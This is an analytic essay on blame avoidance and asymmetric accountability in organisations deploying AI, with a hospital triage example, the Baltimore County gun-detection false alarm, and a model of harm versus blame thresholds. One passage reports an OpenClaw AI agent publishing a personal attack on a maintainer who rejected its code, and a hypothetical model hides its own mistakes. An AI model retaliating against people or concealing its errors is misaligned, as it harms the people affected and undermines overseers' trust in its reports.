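# Blame avoidance and asymmetric accountability in how organisations respond to AI risk

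## Blame, accountability and the two ways to misjudge a risk

Blame avoidance means acting, organising or speaking to escape blame for a bad outcome, before or after it happens. Much of the early research concerned elected politicians who wanted to cut popular programmes without losing votes. Scholars of public administration have since studied it in ministries, regulators and public services. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because organisations must decide how to respond to the dangers of AI while the evidence is still limited, and the people who decide have jobs and reputations to protect. These organisations include the developers that build AI systems, the deployers that use them (businesses, hospitals, government departments) and the regulators that supervise both.

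Suppose a manager at a large hospital runs an AI triage tool that reads the notes on each patient arriving in the emergency department and ranks the queue by urgency. One afternoon, a colleague at another hospital reports that the same tool has put several patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, near the bottom of the list. The report is based on eleven patients, and nobody has checked it. The manager cannot find out by evening whether the tool has the same fault at her hospital. She can leave it running or switch it off and have nurses rank patients by hand, which is slower and brings mistakes of its own on a busy night.

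### Two errors, and two kinds of bad response

If she leaves the tool on and the fault is real, that is a missed threat. If she switches it off and it turns out that the colleague misread his data, or that the fault belongs to a version her hospital never installed, that is a false alarm. On Thursday evening, unless she can get better information, she can make one of these errors less likely only by making the other more likely.

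These two terms describe how the facts turned out, not whether she responded sensibly. An overreaction does more harm than good. An underreaction leaves out an action that would have done more good than harm. We should weigh the harm and good by what she could reasonably have expected at the time, since she couldn't know whether the threat was real. So responding to a false alarm can be a good decision. Switching the tool off for one quiet night while an engineer checks it does little harm, and may be worth doing even if there is probably no fault. An organisation can also overreact to a real threat, as when a hospital finds a fault in the triage tool and then bans all software that uses machine learning, including the program that reads its scans well. It can even overreact and underreact at once, as when a committee forbids staff to use chatbots on their phones but leaves the triage tool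 running.

The manager faces asymmetric accountability, meaning she is much more answerable for one error than for the opposite one. If she leaves the tool on and a patient with sepsis dies in the waiting room, it is clear who died and when. The family complains, and somebody will ask her when she read the email that warned of it. If she switches the tool off and the nurses work more slowly, several hundred people wait longer and a few of them probably come to harm, but almost nobody can trace that harm to her.

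The asymmetry can also run the other way. In a hospital whose chief executive has promised the board large savings from the tool, the manager may have to justify every hour it spends offline, while staff attribute a death from sepsis to the disease. The direction matters because it gives some idea of which error she will lean towards. If she picks an option because it protects her, even though she thinks another would be better for the hospital, researchers call her choice a defensive decision.

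People's sense of which error is worse also varies with the circumstances. UCLA Anderson Review describes six experiments in which Eitan Rude and Franklin Shaddy asked nearly 3,500 participants to choose between false positives (people who get a punishment or reward they do not deserve) and false negatives (people who deserve one and do not get it). How participants weighed the two depended on whether the mistake had already happened or was still hypothetical, and on whether the system handed out punishments or rewards. The details may not carry over to triage, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the manager can predict how critics will later judge her from what her colleagues think beforehand.

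### Being answerable to someone

In everyday speech, people use "accountability" loosely as a word of praise. Bovens criticises this looseness in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, and gives the word a narrower meaning that one can check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

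Under that definition, the actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The obligation can be informal, as at a press conference, but the actor must feel bound to turn up. There must also be a chance of consequences, even if none follow. Without that chance, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress, and because a forum may also reward. The consequences can be unofficial, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they can come from outside the forum. Auditors, for example, commonly expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

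On this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability. Bovens treats openness as a precondition, because forums need information, but says it falls short when no specific forum scrutinises what is published. A developer that posts a safety document about its model is transparent, but it becomes accountable when some body can question the document, judge the conduct behind it and attach consequences to that judgement.

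If a patient dies in the waiting room, the hospital manager must answer to several forums: her chief executive, the health regulator, perhaps a coroner and the local paper. For longer waits spread over hundreds of people, she may have to answer to none. This difference makes her position asymmetric even if everyone around her is fair-minded. She would give her account only after the fact, but Bovens notes that accountability also works through anticipation, and a manager who can picture the coroner's questions on Thursday evening will let them influence her decision.

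Blame is broader than accountability, since people can blame someone who owes them no explanation. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration whose work is central to this field, argues that blame requires people to perceive a loss or harm and to perceive someone as responsible for it. Nearly every technique for avoiding blame tries to change one of these perceptions.

### Why blame tends to outweigh credit

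A manager who switches off a faulty tool in time deserves credit, but the hope of credit may not balance the fear of blame. The classic argument for this imbalance is *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), in which the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver held that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains.

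If people feel a loss more than an equal gain, a policy that takes from one group exactly what it gives to another will reduce its author's overall support. A careful politician therefore guards first against losses he could be blamed for. A second argument does not depend on the size of this bias. Someone who loses office can no longer pursue any other goal, so when their position is at risk, avoiding blame comes before everything else they want to do.

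Weaver listed strategies politicians use to avoid blame, such as keeping issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. Most surprisingly, they will give up discretion even where it would earn them credit. For example, a government that makes benefits rise automatically with inflation loses the chance to announce a generous increase, but it no longer has to defend a year without one.

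Weaver was writing about people who face voters, which the hospital manager does not, but those who judge managers show a similar bias. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports on research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results. Officials did not give managers comparable credit for good results. Evidence from welfare reform suggests that voters punish governments for cutbacks and reward them for expansions by about the same amount, so a bias in how people feel about losses may not affect how they vote.

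The strength of the motive also varies among officials. They try to avoid blame in response to the threat they perceive rather than the actual one, and someone in a very secure position may not bother. It therefore seems best to treat Weaver's claim as a strong default and check it in each organisation.

### Three ways to avoid blame

Hood sorted the techniques into three families. According to the memoir *Christopher Hood* (Page and McLean, 2025), he introduced the subject in his 2001 inaugural lecture at Oxford and returned to it in his book *The Blame Game*. The definitions below follow *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007), a study of failures in school examinations. The AI examples come from the invented hospital.

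Presentational strategies try to change what people think through spin, excuses, or arguments that the harm was small or the decision justified. After a death, the hospital might announce that the tool supports clinicians but never replaces them, and that average waiting times have fallen since it was introduced. Both statements could be true and still draw attention away from whether the tool put a dying man at the bottom of the list.

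Agency strategies limit a person's formal responsibility, usually by moving it to somebody else. The hospital can sign a contract that makes the supplier liable for the tool's accuracy. It can set up an AI oversight committee of fourteen people, so that no individual is responsible for a decision. Or it can require the triage nurse to press "confirm" on every ranking. This may provide human oversight, but if the nurse has six seconds per patient and no practical way to disagree, its main effect is that the nurse can be blamed when a ranking is wrong.

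Policy strategies involve choosing rules and procedures that leave little discretion and attract little criticism. The manager could adopt a rule that she switches off any AI tool as soon as a written safety concern arrives, or a rule that she keeps any tool running for as long as the regulator approves it. Either would be easy to defend at an inquiry. But the first rule will produce many false alarms, the second will miss threats that the regulator has not yet noticed, and she does not have to ask how good the evidence is under either. According to the political scientist Andrew Massey, who reviewed the book, Hood worried most that avoiding blame leads organisations to handle risk inflexibly and unintelligently.

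These categories alone are weak grounds for accusing anyone of avoiding blame. Organisations set up expert committees partly for their expertise, and a fixed rule allows quick decisions at any hour. Officials may also shelter behind a complicated structure that somebody else built years earlier for other reasons. Page and McLean observe that Hood's book mostly categorises and describes the strategies, and alerts readers to how common they are. There is less evidence on how often blame avoidance drives a design. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined six British systems for regulating risk and found that only half had come under substantial pressure to be more open. The organisations under pressure responded in various ways, and the overall pattern partly fitted a staged response aimed at preventing blame. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only a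 few cases.

### Before the event and after it

The three families are not equally available before and after a matter becomes public. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) distinguishes the two situations using Machiavelli's advice that a prince be a fox to spot traps and a lion to frighten wolves. In anticipatory blame avoidance, the official acts as the fox, trying to keep a potentially embarrassing matter from becoming a public issue and preparing a good position in case it does. In reactive blame avoidance, the official acts as the lion, once the matter is public and critics are blaming particular people.

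Agency and policy strategies belong mostly to the first stage. After a death, a hospital manager can credibly point to the advice of a committee that has met every month for two years, but not to one set up the following week. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who decide on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals. These officials bear the political responsibility and often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. The commission may well improve the decisions, but it also lets the official point to the experts' advice if a released prisoner kills someone. To arrange this kind of protection, an official needs to see the danger coming and have the authority to reassign responsibilities. Many people who see a problem with an AI tool lack that authority.

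The calculation also differs between the two stages. Before any blame arrives, officials face a trade-off, because they get no credit for success they have hidden or delegated. If the hospital hands every decision about the tool to its supplier, the manager cannot later present herself as the person who made it safe. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect more blame-spreading arrangements in fields where crises are frequent and feelings run high, since protection matters more there than the lost credit. Once people are being blamed, the trade-off disappears and they put all their effort into defending themselves. By then they are mostly limited to presentation, such as justifying or reframing what happened, launching an inquiry, or promising a reform that may be only symbolic.

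Hood and his co-authors tested how the second stage unfolds in two British examination failures. In Scotland in 2000, missing or incomplete data affected the results of some 16,700 of about 147,000 candidates. In England in 2002, a dispute over whether exam boards had shifted grade boundaries led to regrading. The researchers coded officials' responses over roughly 100 days of press coverage. They expected officials to deny the problem first, then admit it while denying responsibility, and accept both only when other defences had failed. The responses fitted this pattern only loosely. Ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility, but the opening stance in each case went beyond simple denial, and fresh rounds of blame followed events, such as resignations, that might have been expected to end the matter.

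Hood and colleagues also doubted that presentational strategies work well, or that delegating to an agency protects a minister when operations fail. The chair of England's exams authority left in late September, but the Education Secretary still resigned four weeks later. Two cases from one country cannot settle the matter, but they raise the possibility that organisations spend money on protective arrangements and make worse decisions because of them, yet get less protection than they expected.

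For AI, the anticipatory stage of blame avoidance probably deserves more attention than it gets. A public row over a failed system is easy to study, but the choices that decided who would be blamed, such as the contract, the committee and the "confirm" button, were made much earlier and drew little notice. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that anticipatory blame avoidance is hard to research because when it works perfectly there is no scandal to examine. They suggest comparing fields that attract different amounts of blame to see whether the more blame-prone ones have more of these arrangements.

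### What blame is good for

Hood saw some value in blame and did not think organisations should simply blame people less. According to Princeton University Press's summary of his book *The Blame Game*, he thought blaming was not all bad and could help to pin down responsibility. The alternative he had in mind was an organisation whose procedures seem to ensure that nobody is responsible for anything. Massey adds that fear of blame discourages people from bending safety rules and from corruption, and keeps their actions honest, if not their thoughts.

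The same holds in the hospital. If the manager knew that nobody could ever ask her about the triage tool, she might worry less, but she would also have one less reason to read her colleague's report. Her difficulty on Thursday is that almost all the questions would be about one kind of mistake. If a regulator asked about the patients who waited too long as well as the one who died, she would be just as exposed to blame but much less tempted to err in a particular direction.

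## Mapping who can be blamed, by whom and for what

The hospital manager could have worked out most of her position before her colleague's email arrived. She needed a table with a row for everyone involved with the triage tool. Its columns would show which forums judge each person, how visible that person's errors would be to those forums, how easily somebody could trace the errors to that person, and how soon they would show. Timing matters because people change jobs, and a successor may be blamed for a mistake that takes three years to surface.

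Five rows cover most AI systems: the developer, the deployer, the manager who decides how staff use the system, the front-line operator who acts on its output, and the regulator. Each column about errors needs separate entries for missed threats and false alarms, because a single entry such as "highly exposed" would hide the asymmetry in blame between the two.

Contracts, complaints procedures and inspectors' legal remits will supply some of the entries in the table. An earlier incident is usually a better guide because it shows who actually asked questions and who had to answer them. The public record of a false alarm at an American high school in October 2025 is detailed enough to fill in most of the table.

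### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In 2023, Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland began using gun-detection software from the company Omnilert. The software searches security camera images and sends an alert when it finds something that looks like a firearm. Trained staff in the district's safety department then check the image. They call the police if they validate the alert, and nothing more should happen if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes", according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

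On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps. The alert went out at 7:04. By 7:06 the district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a liaison from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who did not know it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer phoned the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon, and drew their guns on the student.

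Maryland's Inspector General for Education, an independent state investigator, investigated the case after several complaints and reported in November 2025. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the alert went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators thought that someone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the second text, which cancelled the alert. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds. District officials said they had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the investigators could not verify this because they received no attendance logs. They recommended that the district review how many people get each alert, have staff use Omnilert's app instead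 of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

Even the cause of the alert is in dispute. *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security System*, in Campus Safety Magazine, quotes an Omnilert spokesman who attributed it to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it. The Inspector General concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag, and found no bias in the software. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather doubts the finding on bias. He has asked whether the principal would have raised the alarm over white teenagers.

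On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. Their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law say in *Omnilert*, a page about the lawsuit, that the four were waiting for a lift home from football practice when officers handcuffed and searched them. The students allege that the police acted unlawfully, that Omnilert was negligent, and that school officials had no adequate procedures to stop an armed response to a false alert. In their complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026), they allege that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts,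 passing on cancellations and training staff.

### The map for Kenwood High School

Assigning people to rows takes some judgement. The principal runs the school but was a front-line operator in the alert system, who received a picture on a phone and had to decide whether to act. The manager's row goes to the director of school safety, whose department decides which alerts reach the police. The regulator's row is the loosest fit. The Inspector General can investigate schools and the companies that sell to them, and the Maryland Center for School Safety, a state body, studies how schools detect weapons.

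The alert was false, so the entries for a missed gun are estimates. Those for the false alarm rest mostly on what happened.

| Actor | Who judges them | How visible each error is | How easily others can trace it to them | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: Omnilert | The district, as its customer; a court, since the students sued | Missed gun: very, if someone fires it. False alarm: staff see it, outsiders rarely do | Missed gun: easily, if the footage shows a gun. False alarm: the alert easily, the armed response less so | Missed gun: at once or never. False alarm: to staff in two minutes, to a court in thirteen months |
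| Deployer: Baltimore County Public Schools | Parents, the Inspector General, county politicians, the court | Missed gun: very, if someone fires it. False alarm: very, once police draw guns | Easily for both, since the district bought the system and checks the alerts | Missed gun: at once or never. False alarm: in public within about a week |
| Manager: director of school safety | The superintendent, the Inspector General | Missed gun: very, if the department had cancelled a true alert. False alarm: hardly, if the department cancels it | Very easily for both, since the published timeline gives job titles and minutes | Missed gun: at once or never. False alarm: within minutes |
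| Front-line operator: the principal | The district, parents, the press | Missed gun: very, if the principal had seen the picture and told nobody. False alarm: very, if police come | Very easily for both, through the message and the report at 7:17 | Missed gun: at once or never. False alarm: within minutes of the report |
| Regulator: Inspector General, Center for School Safety | The governor and the legislature | Missed gun: a shooting would raise questions about state policy. False alarm: only through complaints | Hardly for either | Months or years |

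Since the students have also sued individual officials, a court may end up judging people in the manager's and operator's rows too.

Most errors of either kind, false alarms or missed guns, never come to the attention of anyone who could blame somebody for them. Omnilert's software has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% called for police. Presumably most of the rest were false alarms that took up a minute of a few people's time. Missed guns can also go unnoticed. If a student carries a pistol into school and takes it home again, nobody learns that the software failed. The visibility column therefore describes only the bad cases, and counting only the errors that made the news gives a poor idea of how often each kind occurs.

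The entries under "who judges them" also differ greatly in strength. The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education can subpoena witnesses and compel people to produce information, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), but it cannot arrest anyone and mostly recommends changes. In another case that year, a county school board refused to cooperate, which hampered the investigation. The office received 583 complaints in the year to November 2025, escalated 15 for investigation and assigned two for audit. Its mission concerns fraud, waste, abuse and financial mismanagement, which may be why people complained to it that the schools were running an "ineffective and inefficient" AI, though "waste" does not describe very well what happened to a teenager facing drawn guns.

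A politician can also be a forum. County councilman Julian Jones, a candidate for county executive according to The Baltimore Banner, called for a review of the procedures. The following week he commended the schools and the police, after both agencies had gone through the incident with him and shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes. He may well have been right, but his evidence came from the agencies he was judging.

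The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year study to identify methods for detecting deadly weapons in middle and high schools and reporting them rapidly to the police. Officials with that task would have to explain a slow or missed detection, but the task as worded does not mention false alarms.

A real system may need more than five rows. In this case the county police need their own row, because a police liaison helped to cancel the alert and officers from the same department arrived seventeen minutes later.

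### The nearest human

Adding AI to an organisation brings a participant into its decisions that cannot be sacked, sued or embarrassed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when such a system fails, blame tends to fall on the human closest to it, even if that person had little control over the failure. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the human takes the blame and mostly shields the technology and the people who built and bought it.

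The Kenwood case fits this in part. School officials said that Omnilert was working as intended, and the steps they announced were mainly retraining and reminders for administrators and school police officers. That places the fault with the last people to handle the alert. The principal did pass it on, and should have gone to the central safety office first. But the principal probably did not choose to have cancellations arrive as a second text message, or decide that fifteen people should receive each alert. The Inspector General's recommendations, however, covered those arrangements as well as training.

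One can look for crumple zones on the map by comparing how easily others can trace an error to someone with how much that person could have done about it. An error is easy to trace to the triage nurse who has six seconds to press "confirm", but the nurse could have done almost nothing about it.

There is some experimental evidence that people hold a human more responsible for a team's wrongdoing when the other team member is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a bank team, made up of either two humans or a human and an AI system, that had done something wrong with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing indicated which member was at fault. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants gave the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility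 when the other member was an AI. This held even when they imagined being the human themselves, where one would expect people to make excuses. Of the explanations tested, the best supported was that participants thought of the AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seemed to be the one with a choice. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis beforehand, and all four used bank loans. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to other office work more reliably than its size.

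Many critics of automated decisions fear that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame. They expect that if a judge follows a risk score and the defendant reoffends, people will blame the score, but that if she overrides it, they will blame her more than if there had been no score. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested both predictions in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. In their first experiment, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. Some read that the judge decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised her, and that she had either followed the advice or gone against it.

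Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Participants blamed her about 9% more when she followed it than when she decided alone, and about 6% more when she overruled it. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a second experiment with a new sample. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. In the second experiment, people who thought she had let the algorithm decide for her held that against her, which may help explain why.

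A study of bail decisions in Kentucky suggests that officials may still believe the advice protects them. A judge's belief about this matters more than the survey result for predicting what she will do.

### Blame that lands on the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign blame they would have put on an AI. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and a data loss. The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

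In the first round, 36% of the jurors put some fault on the AI. When they had to withdraw that blame, they often moved it to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The researchers call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation. That range is too wide to estimate how much blame a given victim would pick up. The researchers also wrote the cases so that victims carried some fault from the start, which made leakage to victims easier than it might be elsewhere. In the kidnapping case, for example, the victim had posted the videos that made the voice cloning possible, whereas four students waiting for a lift would be harder to fault.

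In a third round, the researchers explained some of the rules that American courts use to turn percentages of fault into money, and showed jurors the effect of their choices. Jurors rarely changed their answers enough to cross a threshold that affected payment. So a change in the liability rules may alter who pays without altering whom people blame.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that in some arrangements nobody is in a position to answer for an AI system, however hard people try to hold someone to account. Its framework of nine categories and 20 themes is based on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals from technical, legal and other backgrounds. Anyone mapping blame will encounter several of these themes. One is blame deflection, for example through disclaimers and terms of service. Another is nominal responsibility, where somebody is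 responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. A third, which emerged only from the interviews, is that the people building or running the systems have never heard of the standards that exist.

The researchers turned each theme into a question and applied all 20 questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out long tasks on its own. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to a widely used piece of software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Nobody could identify the person running the agent for more than a week, so the deployer's row would have been blank on a map of the incident. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

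The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case. That number is hard to interpret because they picked a striking case and did not apply the questions to a well-run system for comparison. The number of interview passages behind each theme is weak evidence of how common the theme is, and nominal responsibility rests on six passages in all. The claim that accountability is impossible "regardless of effort" is also weaker than it sounds, since the researchers accept that changing the arrangement can make it possible again. The 20 questions are probably most useful for finding rows of the map with nobody in them. Kenwood has the reverse problem, because everyone involved is identifiable and there are so many of them that each can blame somebody else.

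### Built in-house or bought

The experiments so far concern individuals. For the deployer's row, the best evidence is *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. But they assigned more responsibility to organisations that had developed the algorithm in-house than to those that had obtained it from outside.

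This gives a public body a reason to buy its AI system even when building one would be safer, and the researchers warn that outsourcing could leave gaps in accountability. The supplier does not necessarily take on the blame that the public body avoids. The mock-juror study cannot settle this either, because its deployer also represents the developer, and its researchers regard the split between the two companies as mainly a matter for their contract.

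The developer's row is therefore the least certain in the table, though the law may settle part of it. Under a 2026 Colorado law, courts hearing certain discrimination claims about automated decisions apportion fault between developers and deployers. The Kenwood students have sued Omnilert directly, and *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026) treats their suit as a test for the whole industry. If they win, developers of such systems will have to take false alarms more seriously than the table suggests they do now.

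### What a map-maker can assume

The experiments made different comparisons, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Ozer and colleagues compared a judge who had advice with a judge who had none, and found little change. Nyilasy and colleagues compared people with an AI partner to people with a human partner, and found that the person fared worse with the AI. Both results make sense if a human partner takes some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the person, while an AI takes very little of it.

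How participants were asked to assign blame also matters. The mock jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so any fault they took off the AI had to go to someone else. Ozer's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. A court dividing damages is more like the mock jury, while a newspaper or an angry public meeting is more like Ozer's study. Blaming the software may therefore help an official a little in court but not at all in the press or at a public meeting.

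A reasonable starting assumption is therefore that AI advice will not protect the person who acts on it from blame, and that an organisation remains answerable for what its software does. It is less safe to assume that the front-line operator will always be blamed most, or that buying a system moves blame to the seller. The measured effects are mostly modest, and the details of a case, such as who had seen a cancellation and when, could easily outweigh them.

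These experiments can't fill in the columns that matter most for asymmetry, because none of them compares missed threats with false alarms in the same decision. In Ozer's scenario the judge always releases a man who goes on to kill, so the study leaves out the judge who follows the algorithm and jails someone harmless. The other experiments also begin after some harm has occurred. Anyone mapping blame has to make the comparison using complaints, logs and the remits of the people who will be asking the questions.

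The map also needs a date, because exposure to blame changes over time. Before October 2025, officials in Baltimore County could reasonably have regarded false alarms as a minor nuisance, since staff had cancelled many alerts without trouble. Since then, a single false alarm has led to a state investigation, a councilman's review and a lawsuit.

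## Predicting whether an organisation will do too much or too little

A map of blame shows who answers for which errors. Predicting what those people will do requires comparing two probabilities, one based on harm and the other on blame. The harm threshold is the probability of a threat above which acting does less expected harm than not acting. The blame threshold is the probability above which acting brings the decision-maker less expected blame than not acting. The organisation will tend to do too little if the blame threshold is higher than the harm threshold, and too much if it is lower.

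### Deriving the thresholds

The probability that the threat is real is p. The harm from a missed threat, L_m, is the extra harm that follows if the threat is real and nobody acts. The harm from a false alarm, L_f, is the extra harm that follows if somebody acts and there is no threat.

Not acting is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is p × L_m. Acting is a mistake only if there is no threat, which has a probability of 1 − p, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × L_f. Acting therefore does less harm when

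p × L_m > (1 − p) × L_f

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving every term with p to the left gives p × (L_m + L_f) > L_f. Dividing by the sum in brackets gives

p > L_f / (L_f + L_m)

The right-hand side is the harm threshold. Someone who cared only about blame would do the same sum with B_m, the blame for a missed threat, and B_f, the blame for a false alarm. That person would act when

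p > B_f / (B_f + B_m)

If stopping a real threat would earn the decision-maker credit, the credit lost by not acting counts towards B_m.

Each threshold depends only on a ratio, so harm and blame can be in different units. An analyst can count harm in patients and rate blame on a rough scale of how bad each outcome would be for the decision-maker's career. For the same reason, doubling the blame for both errors doesn't change the blame threshold.

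### An organisation that does too little and one that does too much

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model when a tester reports signs that it hides its own mistakes. An executive can delay the release by a month to investigate. Releasing the model does a harm of 100 if the problem is real, and delaying does a harm of 1 if it isn't. The harm threshold is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%, so the executive should delay even if the tester is probably wrong.

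He puts his blame at 10 if the model causes harm, because the harm will happen months later in other companies' products. He puts it at 5 if he delays needlessly, because investors and colleagues will know within a week who ordered the delay. His blame threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 10), or about 33%. If the probability of harm is between 1% and 33%, he will release a model that he ought to hold back. At 10%, for example, the expected harm is 10 if he releases it and 0.9 if he delays, but his expected blame is 1 if he releases it and 4.5 if he delays.

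The hospital manager with the triage tool has the opposite problem. On a busy night, leaving a faulty tool running causes a harm of 100, and switching off a sound one causes a harm of 20, because hundreds of patients wait longer. The harm threshold is 20 / (20 + 100), or about 17%. Her blame is 100 for a death that people can trace to an email she had read, and 1 for the longer waits, so her blame threshold is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%. If she thinks there is a 5% chance the tool is faulty, she will switch it off, although the expected harm is 19 if she does and 5 if she leaves it on.

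On a quiet night the nurses can easily rank patients by hand, so the harm from a false alarm might be only 2. The harm threshold then falls to about 2%, so switching the tool off at 5% is the right decision, even though her motive is just as defensive as on the busy night.

| Decision | Harm: missed threat / false alarm | Harm threshold | Blame: missed threat / false alarm | Blame threshold | Probabilities at which blame leads to the wrong choice |
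|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the model | 100 / 1 | 1% | 10 / 5 | 33% | 1% to 33% (does too little) |
| Switch off the tool, busy night | 100 / 20 | 17% | 100 / 1 | 1% | 1% to 17% (does too much) |
| Switch off the tool, quiet night | 100 / 2 | 2% | 100 / 1 | 1% | 1% to 2% (does too much) |

Outside these ranges, avoiding blame and avoiding harm lead to the same choice. Inside them, some mistakes are worse than others. The executive's worst decisions come just below 33%, where he still releases the model despite fairly strong evidence of danger. The manager's worst decisions come just above 1%, where she disrupts a busy department because of the weakest warnings.

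People care about harm as well as blame. If the executive added the two, weighting a unit of each equally, his threshold for acting would be 6 / 116, or about 5%. The manager's would be 21 / 221, or about 10%. Mixed motives always produce a threshold between the one based on harm alone and the one based on blame alone, so they make the error smaller without changing its direction. An organisation that punishes both errors more severely can therefore make worse decisions, because blame then counts for more in the sum.

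These numbers are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the direction of the error depends only on whether the ratio of blame is larger or smaller than the ratio of harm. In the executive's case, a missed threat does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm but is only twice as bad for him, so the ratios differ by a factor of 50. Either ratio could be off by a factor of ten and the prediction would still hold. Where the two ratios are close, it is better not to predict.

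The prediction also depends on who can make the decision. If any one of five managers can switch a tool off alone, the organisation will act once the evidence passes the lowest of their five blame thresholds. If all five must agree, the evidence has to pass the highest. Someone who can only report a worry weighs blame differently, because a report does not commit the organisation to anything. An easy measure that outsiders can see may tempt all of them, since it can reduce the blame for a missed threat without reducing the threat.

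### What raises or lowers the blame

The executive's blame of 10 for a missed threat looks low if a serious failure would end his career. Suppose that losing his job counts as 100, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone recognises that the model caused the harm, a 40% chance that they then trace it to his decision to release, and a 50% chance that he is still at the company by then. His expected blame is 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10. Delaying the release would bring him only a reprimand, which he scores at 5, but people would certainly notice the delay and know he was responsible while he was still there. Visibility, traceability and the time before blame arrives can therefore reduce a penalty 20 times as severe as a reprimand to one that counts only twice as much.

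An organisation can change any of these factors separately. Without making penalties harsher, it can make a missed threat easier to trace by recording who approved each release, and make a false alarm more visible by counting the patients who waited longer while the triage tool was off.

Hindsight also raises the blame, because critics judge the decision after they know the result. In *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, a study of foreign policy, Meyer (2016) points out that people who know what happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. His example is the supposedly plentiful early warnings of the genocide in Rwanda, many of which lack detail or credibility on closer examination. After a death, the email about eleven patients will look like a much clearer warning than it did on Thursday afternoon.

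The blame a manager faces depends partly on what rivals do, because critics compare organisations. If every hospital in the region keeps the tool running, a manager who does the same can say that she followed normal practice, and B_m falls. If she alone switches it off and finds nothing wrong, she has to justify acting differently from everyone else, and B_f rises. Once most of the other hospitals have switched it off, both effects reverse. This could keep a whole industry inactive for a long time and then make it act all at once, without much change in the evidence.

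Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, built a model of the COVID-19 lockdowns from the responses of three countries. In the model, fear builds up, spreads and leads governments to imitate each other. But imitation is not always defensive, because a government that knows little about a new virus can reasonably treat its neighbours' decisions as evidence.

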